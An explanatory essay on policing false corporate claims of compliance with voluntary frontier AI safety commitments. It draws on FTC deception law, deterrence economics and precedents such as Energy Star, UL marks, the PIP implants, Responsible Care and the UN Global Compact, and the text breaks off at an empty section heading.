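# Policing False Claims of Adherence to Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

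## Voluntary safety commitments and the ways a claim to follow them can be false

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law required the company to make. AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect those models from theft and let outsiders examine them. They made some of these promises to governments, as at the White House in 2023, some in codes that several companies sign, and some in documents that each company writes for itself. A company that has made such a promise can falsely claim to be keeping it. Regulators, trade associations and the owners of quality marks dealt with false claims of this kind long before anyone made them about AI.

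Two invented companies illustrate how a claim to follow a voluntary safety commitment can be false. Larkfield writes on its website that it has signed an industry code on AI safety, but it never did. Pellam did sign the code, which requires it to test each new model before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Pellam skips the test in the rush to ship its latest model, but leaves this sentence on its website: "We test every model for biological-weapons risk before release." Anyone with the code's list of signatories can quickly discover that Larkfield's claim is false, but discovering that Pellam's is false requires seeing its test records or knowing that there are none.

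Larkfield's false statement is a membership claim, meaning a claim that a company belongs to a scheme or has signed a code. Pellam's is a performance claim, meaning a claim that a company does what the scheme, or its own published policy, requires.

### What companies promise, and in what form

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a frontier safety framework, which names the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards that each level of capability triggers. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

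Under most frameworks, the developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk. It then runs tests, usually called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached that level. If it has, the developer applies safeguards before going further. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model crosses the "High" biological threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve documents, and conditions for halting development in eight.

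A code of practice is a shared set of commitments that several companies sign. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory commitments is becoming less clear, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. It kept its older framework, which includes practices beyond the legal requirements, as the foundation.

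In other trades, a business can show that it meets a standard by using a certification mark, a registered sign that the mark's owner licenses for goods or services that meet the owner's standard. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1127* (2023) defines the mark as one that can certify origin, material, quality, accuracy or other characteristics. The same section separately defines the collective mark, which members of an association use and which may indicate only membership. American trademark law therefore already distinguishes signs of membership from signs that goods or services meet a standard.

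A trustmark is a seal that a business displays to show that an outside body vouches for its conduct. Online shops use them heavily. The European Consumer Centres Network's *E-Commerce Trust Marks* (2023) counted 54 trustmarks in Europe and found that many consumers did not know what they signified. Customers who don't know what a seal means are unlikely to notice when a shop has no right to display it.

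### Five kinds of false claim

Larkfield's case is the simplest because the company never joined. Real false claims are often less blatant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a group of cases over Privacy Shield, a scheme that let American companies receive personal data from the European Union. The FTC alleged that four of the companies had applied to join and never finished the process, yet claimed on their websites to be certified.

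A claim can also be false because the membership has lapsed. EmpiriStat, a fifth company in the same group, let its certification run out in 2018 but kept advertising it.

In Pellam's case, a member fails to do what it committed to. EmpiriStat's case also belongs here because, by the FTC's account, the company had also skipped a yearly duty to verify that its published privacy policy was accurate and fully in effect. In guidance on these cases, the FTC told businesses that joining the programme was voluntary, but that a company claiming to participate had to meet the requirements. Most accusations against frontier developers are, or could be, about this kind of failure.

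Fourth, a claim can rest on a certificate from a reviewer that did not check compliance. Suppose Pellam hires a reviewer who reads its policies, talks to two managers, never asks for the test records and issues a clean certificate. Pellam can then point to a genuine document. The commercial pressure towards this outcome is familiar from accounting. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that reviewers want to keep large clients, and that a reviewer who also sells the client consulting or model testing has a conflict of interest. But they add that auditors have a reason to protect their reputations, because companies prefer reputable auditors.

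The last kind of false claim is a promise reworded to hide a breach. A week before the release, Pellam changes "every model" on its website to "every model that we judge to be substantially more capable than the last", and judges that the new model is not. The new sentence may be literally true, but it gives the false impression that Pellam has kept the same promise all along.

Changing a promise is not in itself dishonest, and a framework that nobody could revise would soon be useless. Anthropic's third version of its framework dropped or altered commitments that, the company argued, make sense only if competitors match them. Because the change was public, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, could compare the old promise to pause development with the company's stated reasons for moving away from it. American regulators have already objected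 to hidden changes in how companies handle personal data. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported that the FTC warned AI companies and others that loosening their data practices through a surreptitious, retroactive edit to their terms may be unfair or deceptive. It is plausible, but uncertain, that the FTC would treat a safety framework the same way.

### Where the evidence is

Anyone can use a public list of members to check whether a company ever joined and, if the list includes dates, whether its membership has lapsed. This takes no technical knowledge or cooperation from the company. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* allows a similar check on whether a company has a framework, since it is a public index of the published documents and names companies without one.

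It is harder to check whether a company has carried out its commitments. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who carry out a framework know things that almost everyone else, including senior managers, directors and most employees, does not. They list 24 kinds of evidence a reviewer could use, from organisation charts to system logs, and grade each by confidentiality. Only two are public: what the company publishes, and access to the model through the interface that customers use. Neither would expose Pellam. A capable outsider could learn something about the released model by running a biological-weapons test on it, but could not tell from the results whether Pellam had run one first. The evaluation results and logs needed to determine that are in the most confidential grade.

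Evidence that a certifier was lazy is found in its own working papers, which are also normally private. If a company rewords its commitment, anyone who saved the old page can prove that the text changed, but proving that the change covered up a breach requires evidence of what the company was doing at the time.

Access alone does not always suffice. Employees may hold back from a reviewer for fear of retaliation. And some promises are too loose for anyone to break. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause from Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions; whether it asks ten experts or none, it has complied. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A reviewer can certify compliance with such clauses in good faith, and the certificate will mean very little. (Whether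 a framework is strict enough to make anyone safer is a separate question again. A company can follow a weak one to the letter.)

Who has the evidence also affects who can enforce a promise. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, explain why societies leave some wrongs to private lawsuits and give others to public investigators. Private lawsuits make use of what victims already know about who harmed them. Public investigators are needed when victims lack that knowledge, as with Pellam's customers, who don't know there is anything to sue about.

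### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive acts or practices, but Congress did not define the phrase. In a policy statement that two commissioners opposed, the FTC (1983) identified three elements of deception from decided cases. Pellam's sentence about testing every model can serve as an example for applying them.

First, the company must have said, left out or done something that would probably mislead people. The FTC need not show that the claim fooled any actual customer. The words of an express claim establish its meaning, but for an implied claim the agency looks at the whole document and sometimes asks for outside evidence such as surveys. Pellam's claim is express, and it is false for the latest model. The FTC also treats an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for making it, so Pellam could not defend itself by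 saying that its marketing staff assumed the test had happened.

The FTC then interprets the claim as a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would, or as a reasonable member of the group the seller is addressing would. It disregards outlandish misreadings. The example in its statement, taken from an older ruling, is the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But more than one reading can be reasonable, and a claim that misleads a significant minority is deceptive. A hospital's purchasing officer who takes "every model" to include the model on sale is reading the claim reasonably.

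Puffery, meaning claims too vague or aspirational for a court to treat as fact, is also excluded here. If Pellam had written only that "safety is at the heart of everything we do", the FTC would probably not have acted. An opinion such as "We believe our model is safe" is still actionable if Pellam does not honestly believe it, or if customers would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety, though the company may bring evidence to rebut the presumption. Materiality is probably Pellam's best defence. Unlike a tyre safety test, which protects the driver who buys the tyre, a test for biological-weapons risk mostly protects strangers, so Pellam could argue that a hospital would have bought its billing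 software anyway. Pellam would still have to rebut the presumption for express claims, and plenty of institutions care whether a supplier is reckless. But it has an argument that a tyre maker would not, and the argument would be stronger if Pellam had made its promise only to a government and never repeated it to customers.

### When breaking the promise pays

Suppose the law is clear and Pellam knows it. Will it run the test? The standard way of thinking about this comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company tempted to break a safety promise, the condition for deterrence is

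p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught, L is the total loss if caught (fines, damages, cancelled contracts, a delayed product) and G is the gain from breaking the promise.

Suppose, for illustration, that skipping the test lets Pellam ship a month early, which is worth $20 million, and that Pellam has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter Pellam, the loss from being caught must exceed $20 million divided by 0.10, or $200 million. The threshold would be $40 million at a 50% chance of detection and $2 billion at 1%.

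Errors by the authority raise the threshold. Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence weakens both when the authority clears guilty parties it has detected and when it punishes innocent ones, since honesty then gives less protection. If a is the chance of a mistaken acquittal and c the chance of a mistaken finding of guilt, the condition becomes p × (1 − a − c) × L > G. With a at 20% and c at 5%, Pellam's threshold rises from $200 million to about $267 million.

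Raising fines costs less than hiring inspectors, but statutes cap fines. If Pellam can lose at most $50 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 40% to deter it, and a larger fine isn't available to make up for a lower chance. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the odds of conviction than to a change in the punishment. If the same is true of companies, frontier developers will be harder to deter, because the odds of detecting their false claims are low.

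In the Privacy Shield settlements, the FTC announced a ban on further misrepresentation and a duty to report. Companies faced fines only if they later violated the final order, at up to $42,530 per violation. Pellam would need about 4,700 violations for its fines to reach $200 million, all of them after it had been caught once. Bad publicity and lost customers might cost a company far more than the fine, but only if its customers are paying attention.

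### Four questions for any scheme

The same questions apply whether the scheme concerns electrical goods, personal data or AI models.

1. Is there a public list? A useful one gives the date on which each member joined and keeps the names of those that left.
2. Is the promise specific enough to test? Someone should be able to describe, in advance, the record that would prove a breach.
3. Who looks, and with what access? It matters who pays the reviewer, and whether the reviewer may open test records and speak to staff alone.
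4. Who can impose what loss? Expulsion from a code, withdrawal of a mark, a fine and a damages award can differ a thousandfold, and the figure to set against each is the gain divided by the chance of detection.

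## Certification marks: how the owner of a mark polices its use (1946 to today)

Congress gave certification marks a legal basis in 1946 through the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. An owner that stops controlling who uses its mark can lose the registration, so it has a strong reason to look for false claims, apart from any wish to protect the public.

### The owner's duties

An organisation that wants to register a certification mark must give the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) a copy of its standards and a statement of exactly what the mark certifies. According to the USPTO's *Certification mark applications*, the organisation must also declare that it exercises legitimate control over the mark and does not make or market the goods it certifies. The office gives the example of Energy Star, the US government's energy-efficiency label. On an LG dishwasher, the LG logo identifies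 the brand, while the Energy Star mark, which belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), shows that the dishwasher met the EPA's standard.

The U.S. Code provisions beginning with *Service marks registrable* let states, cities and organisations without any commercial establishment register a mark, provided they control its use. Owners control use through licence agreements. The law firm Finnegan explains that these agreements let an owner refuse businesses that don't meet the standard and withdraw permission from those that stop meeting it.

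The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* gives four grounds on which an owner can lose a certification mark:

- The owner does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so.
- The owner produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark.
- The owner lets others use the mark for some purpose other than certifying.
- The owner discriminates by refusing to certify, or to go on certifying, someone who meets the standard.

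Anyone who believes the registration is harming them can petition on these grounds at any time, as can the FTC, which does not have to pay the fee. Many challenges to an ordinary trademark, by contrast, expire five years after registration.

The second ground stops owners from grading their own products, although Congress clarified in 1998 that they may advertise their certification programmes. The fourth stops them from using a standard to shut out businesses they dislike or find inconvenient. Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, describes a difficult case from Alaska. The state's Division of Agriculture, which owns the "Alaska Grown" mark, declined to certify cannabis grown, harvested and sold within the state for fear of losing federal funding.

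### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety-testing organisation, owns the UL mark found on many electrical goods. It tests samples of a product and then authorises the manufacturer to put the mark on the rest. Its inspectors visit the factory unannounced to check that new goods still match the samples that passed. UL also examines marked goods on sale and publishes warnings naming products that carry its mark without permission. Customs officers can seize goods with counterfeit UL marks at the border.

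UL's policing still leaves gaps, and a plastics company once argued that they justified cancelling UL's registrations. UL's president had reportedly testified that the mark was the manufacturer's declaration, not UL's, that a product met UL's standards. The plastics company also alleged that some plastic pipe elbows carrying the mark had failed impact tests. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 1990, holding that a mark's owner must take reasonable steps to prevent the public from being misled but need not control the mark perfectly.

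### Penalties for copying a mark

An owner that finds its mark on goods it never certified can sue. Under the U.S. Code's *Recovery for violation of rights*, it can recover the infringer's profits as well as its own losses. To recover profits, it has to prove only the infringer's sales, and the infringer must prove any costs it wants to deduct. If the infringer knowingly used a counterfeit, the court must normally award three times the profits or losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. An owner that would struggle to prove profits or losses can instead choose an award within fixed limits, from $1,000 to $200,000 for each counterfeit mark on each type of goods, or up to $2 million if the copying was wilful.

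If a company that uses a fake mark stands to lose three times the profit it makes from doing so, its expected loss exceeds its gain whenever the chance of being caught is above one in three, however large the gain. An unlicensed user may well face a chance that high where the mark's owner publishes a list of certified products, since any customer or competitor can look the product up.

Counterfeiting is also a crime. In U.S. trademark law, marks include certification marks, and a counterfeit is a spurious mark that is identical to, or substantially indistinguishable from, a registered one. Under the U.S. Code's *Trafficking in counterfeit goods or services*, an individual who knowingly sells goods under a counterfeit mark faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $2 million for a first offence. A company faces a fine of up to $5 million, or up to $15 million for a repeat offence.

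Larkfield, the invented company that never joined the code it claimed to have signed, would risk these penalties if it copied a registered safety mark onto its product. Pellam, which joined and then skipped a test, probably would not, because the criminal and civil definitions of a counterfeit both exclude marks on goods whose maker had permission to use the mark on that type of goods when it made them. When a licensee lets its standards slip, the owner can withdraw its licence and sue if it keeps using the mark, and the FTC can treat the mark as a deceptive claim, but both must wait until someone discovers the lapse.

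### The covert test of Energy Star

In June 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, began testing how easily a company could obtain the Energy Star mark without deserving it. The EPA had launched Energy Star in 1992 and by 2009 ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. Manufacturers had qualified more than 40,000 product models. A false claim could be worth a lot of money, because federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried the mark or had a similar federal designation, and the government was about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for Energy Star appliances.

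For *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the programme telephoned them or visited their addresses, and in two cases nobody looked at the website before approving the company. The programme's rules allowed partners to download the certification labels only after qualifying a product, but the invented companies got access to the labels before they had qualified any.

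The investigators then submitted 20 invented products whose claimed efficiency figures met the requirements. The programme approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

| Invented product | What the application contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | A description of a petrol-powered device the size of a small generator | Approved |
| Room air cleaner | No safety file number; the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached | Approved in 11 days |
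| Dehumidifier | Efficiency 20% better than the best similar product on the list | Approved after the company confirmed the figure by email |
| Computer monitor | Plausible figures | Approved within 30 minutes |
| Metal roof panel | Invented test results | Approved in about a month |
| Ventilating fan | A claim that a named institute had tested it | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | No certification from a designated laboratory | Rejected |
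| Decorative light string | Test results from an invented laboratory | No decision |

The alarm clock's model name was "Black Gold", and its marketing description included the phrase "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description. The clock had gone through an automated system that sent products to a human reviewer only when their figures looked unusual, and the clock's figures were plausible.

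Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body, and this requirement worked when officials contacted that body or insisted on its certificate. Officials asked the Home Ventilating Institute about the fan, learned that the institute had never tested it, and rejected the fan. The air cleaner needed a UL file number, but the investigators left that space blank. When an official asked about it, they emailed that the product met UL's standard, and the official accepted this without asking UL.

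Real businesses trusted the label too. One of the invented companies received requests for large, recurring orders of a nonexistent power adapter from buyers who had found it on the Energy Star website.

Officials told GAO that the warning on application forms, which said that false statements to the government are a crime, would deter cheats. GAO's investigators replied that the warning cited the wrong title of the US Code, appeared on only some product forms and was missing from the partnership agreements.

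GAO tested how companies got into the programme, so its results do not show how many would have kept the label once their products were on sale. Officials said they relied on later checks, including manufacturers testing one another's products and reporting what they found. Rivals had caught at least one company, LG. After they complained about how it measured the energy use of some refrigerators, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with LG in 2008 and later ordered it to remove the label from some models. But inspectors general at both agencies had found that neither agency had a robust programme for testing products already on the market. Later checks would also have come too late to protect the first customers to buy a mislabelled product.

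### Certification by outsiders, and retesting

The EPA had published a plan for stricter checks in December 2009, while the investigation was still under way. By September 2010, it had announced that it would end self-certification (Schwartz, *Energy Star to Require Third-Party Testing*, 2010). The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) dates the change to 2011. Since then, manufacturers have had to have a product tested in a laboratory that the EPA recognises, and the results approved by an outside certification body, before the product can carry the label. They could still use their own unaccredited laboratories if they joined a scheme under which outsiders witnessed or supervised the tests (Consulting-Specifying Engineer, *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*).

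This would have stopped most of GAO's fictitious products, because a company with no product has nothing to send to a laboratory. It is harder to catch a manufacturer that submits a good refrigerator and then sells a cheaper version under the same name. To do so, certification bodies retest a share of the models on sale every year. They choose at least half of these at random. The rest may include models that failed before, sell in large numbers or have been challenged by a competitor. The certification body obtains each product itself, so the manufacturer cannot supply a specially prepared one. Under Energy Star rules, it then sends the product to a third-party laboratory.

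In its summary for 2023, Energy Star (2024) counted 1,218 models that had completed this testing. The programme disqualified 74, which Energy Star describes as a compliance rate of 94%. The rate across all labelled products may be higher, since some models were tested because someone already suspected them. The EPA publishes the names of disqualified products and checks online each year for sellers still attaching the logo to them. When light bulbs failed unusually often, it put the companies associated with the worst manufacturers under closer supervision.

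Manufacturers pay for the retesting, which creates a conflict of interest. The Department of Energy partly offsets this by paying for some tests itself, targeting products that have a history of failure or use a new technology. Certifiers can also neglect to recheck. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe, a seller of online privacy seals, of doing this.

An owner can also lose interest in its mark. According to Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026), the Trump administration tried to close Energy Star in 2025, but Congress gave it dedicated funding in a budget law that President Trump signed. The law set aside at least $33 million for the 2026 fiscal year. In March 2026, the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed that the department would take the lead in running the programme, and they plan to finish the transfer by July 2027. Congress has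 not decided which agency will get the money after that. *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*, from the American engineering society ASME, reported a House proposal for about $33 million in 2027 that would still go through the EPA.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA has not worked on updating its specifications since early 2025. The programme normally reviews the specification for a type of product once labelled models reach about half of the market, because a label that most products carry no longer helps buyers find the efficient ones. If nobody updates the standard, the label becomes less informative even if every labelled refrigerator complies.

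### The CE mark and the PIP breast implants

The European Union still relies on self-certification for many products. Manufacturers must put the CE mark on goods such as toys and electrical equipment before selling them there. In most cases they assess the product themselves and sign a declaration that it complies with EU law. National authorities check goods afterwards and can order a non-compliant product off the market. The system resembles Energy Star before 2011, except that the mark is compulsory and the standards behind it are law.

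For riskier products, EU law requires an outside assessment first. A maker of breast implants has to hire a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. It never had the implants inspected or examined PIP's business records, which would have included its silicone purchases. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

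Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too, should compensate the women. In a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records, but must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court left it to national law to determine whether a notified body is liable to patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed her claim, but in a different case in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

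So a certifier can follow the usual procedure, miss a fraud that lasts for years and still have a respectable defence in court. The EU responded by changing the procedure in its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

### A mark for frontier AI safety

A frontier developer could not own a mark for its own models, because an owner may not market what it certifies. An association of developers would be legally separate from its members, but it would have a reason to be lenient with them. A university, a non-profit or a government agency would be a more credible owner. Any owner would have to license the mark to every developer that met the standard, including those whose leaders it distrusted.

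An AI standard would be harder to write than Energy Star's. Anyone can buy a refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses. Part of an AI standard could work the same way. A certifier could ask a released model for help making a biological weapon, thousands of times and in many different ways, and record how often it refuses. But a developer can change a model after release much more easily than a manufacturer can change a refrigerator it has sold. A certificate would have to specify the version tested and expire when the developer replaced it.

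If a company promises to test a model before release or guard it against theft, the licence would have to let inspectors arrive unannounced, read test records and system logs, and speak to staff alone. UL's factory visits are a better precedent for this than Energy Star's laboratory tests. The inspectors who visited PIP had access to the premises, but they announced their visits in advance and did not read the business records.

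Pellam would also need a reason to want the mark. Otherwise it could refuse an inspection, give up its licence and carry on selling. Energy Star matters to manufacturers partly because federal agencies and rebate schemes favour products that carry it. If governments, hospitals or insurers required a safety mark for AI models, losing it could cost a developer far more than most fines.

No registered certification mark for frontier AI safety appears to exist. Some AI companies hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but these do not certify that a particular model is safe. An organisation that intends to start certifying models could apply to the USPTO now, but the office would not register the mark until at least one developer was using it.

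## Industry codes and what happened to members who did not comply (1988 to 2020s)

The owner of a certification mark may not sell what it certifies. Industry codes have no such rule, and the companies that make the promises often run the association that enforces them. Economists could measure the results in the chemical industry because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987.

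### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' share prices fell along with Union Carbide's. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% to 14%, and in industry polls only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Careful companies suffered for their rivals' carelessness and could do little about it alone. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that associations had regulated their members only in industries that people distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

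The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1988, and members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six sets of management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. There were more than 100 practices, but, as *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out, they set no level of performance. For example, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but chose how much to reduce, so in principle it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

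Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one. Its board consisted of executives from member companies, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. The minutes of the association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1992) record "discomfort with third party audits" in a discussion of the code's credibility. Members had joined on the understanding that they need only make some progress each year, at their own pace. At the same meeting, the committee endorsed a budget with $10 million for publicising Responsible Care and about $1 million for the programme itself.

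Members had to make their safety and environmental policies public, and in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group tested this promise by telephoning 192 of their plants with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, which covered members' management processes but not their compliance with the law. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information that the code required.

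### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox examined whether members of Responsible Care were reducing their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, the government's public record of factory emissions, on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

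Raw tonnages would have been misleading, so they first weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size and branch

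They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how the averages changed from year to year.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. In a separate test of total emissions, members improved no faster after 1990 than they had before the code, while the rest of the industry sped up. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were also more likely to join.

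The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

King and Lenox gave two explanations for why a code like this might fail. The first is adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join. If a scheme cannot turn them away, membership lets them pass for careful companies, and after an accident they can tell a court that they followed accepted practice. (Benjamin Edelman later looked for the same effect among websites with privacy seals.) The second is moral hazard, in which a company that already has this protection stops spending money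 to deserve it. Either way, the company free rides on a reputation that more careful members pay for. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) also describes free riders outside the scheme, which benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining.

The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first appears. Most of the members in 1990 had presumably joined the association before the code existed, for its lobbying and other services, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards or that clean ones left. Moral hazard can arise without any such change in membership, as long as nobody checks whether members comply.

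Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox's 2000 study had not properly separated the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they addressed this using information about each company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it is already doing some of the work, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change emissions at Dow's Louisiana plant. The study can therefore use differences in emissions at plants like the one in Louisiana to estimate the effect of membership. In the final version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the scheme. This supports the harsher reading of King and Lenox's results.

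Yet the same two economists found that the code reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

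A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company therefore has reason to follow good advice about preventing explosions even if nobody checks whether it does.

The code also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others less after Responsible Care began. The code was at least a partial success for the companies that created it, whatever happened to emissions.

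### What outside certification changed

The industry initially resisted the criticism but then changed the programme. In 2002 Yosie, a vice-president responsible for the programme, told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and required outside verification of a new security programme (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). That June the association approved outside certification for the whole of Responsible Care. Members had to obtain certificates between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew them every three years.

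Another motive, besides embarrassment, was that a company could no longer distinguish itself by doing what the law already required. According to figures cited in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

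Independent auditors now visit a member's headquarters and some of its plants. They check that the company has a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. Pellam could pass a similar audit by showing a well-written testing procedure, unless the auditor asked for the records of the test it skipped.

Certification seems to have made little difference. The published version of Vidovic and colleagues' study (2019) compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants once the requirement took effect, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The code may already have reduced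 accidents, perhaps leaving auditors less to improve, but that explanation does not apply to emissions.

King has taken a more favourable view. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he cites his research with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, in which members had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. The association itself, the American Chemistry Council, reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 26% fall in its members' rate of employee injuries and illnesses since 2017 (*Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026*, 2026). Without a comparison with non-members, the fall cannot be credited to the audits.

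Certification also left decisions about expulsion to the association. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reported that 21 state legislators once asked the association to expel three makers of flame retardants for what they considered unethical conduct, but the legislators could not force it to do so. The threat of expulsion may matter a good deal. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 companies, in which the programmes that had avoided attracting dirtier companies had a history of expelling members.

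The American nuclear industry had a stronger threat. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected members' plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case carried out its own inspection and shut the plant down. King and Lenox suggest that a code needs "informed outsiders" of this kind, who know what a company is doing and have no reason to protect it. They also warn that outsiders would struggle to become informed in most industries, which have nothing like the Toxic Release Inventory. No comparable inventory records which safety tests AI developers run or skip.

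### The UN Global Compact and missing reports

Some codes expel members in large numbers. The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Participants must publish a yearly progress report. Under the original delisting rule, described in a Compact press release on CSRwire, the Compact listed a company that missed a deadline as "non-communicating" on its website. A company that missed two in a row became "inactive", and the Compact removed it after a year of inactivity.

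The Compact first applied the rule in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies. It removed another 657 in 2014, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*, but new members more than replaced them, with 729 companies joining and 372 leaving in the second half of that year. The UN Global Compact's public list, *Delisted Participants*, had 16,095 names in August 2024 and 19,165 by May 2025, though not all of these are companies. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, noticed that the Compact had removed charities, associations and similar bodies in a single month, also for failing to report.

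In August 2024, the Compact's list still gave only one reason for removal: failure to report progress by the deadline. This is because the Compact's staff can easily spot a missing report, but they would need investigators at the mine to find out whether a mining company mistreats its workers. As a result, a small business that behaves well but forgets its paperwork loses its place, while a company like Pellam can keep its place by filing a false report on time.

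The list is more useful against former members that still advertise their participation, because it gives the date on which each one left.

### The Bangladesh Accord

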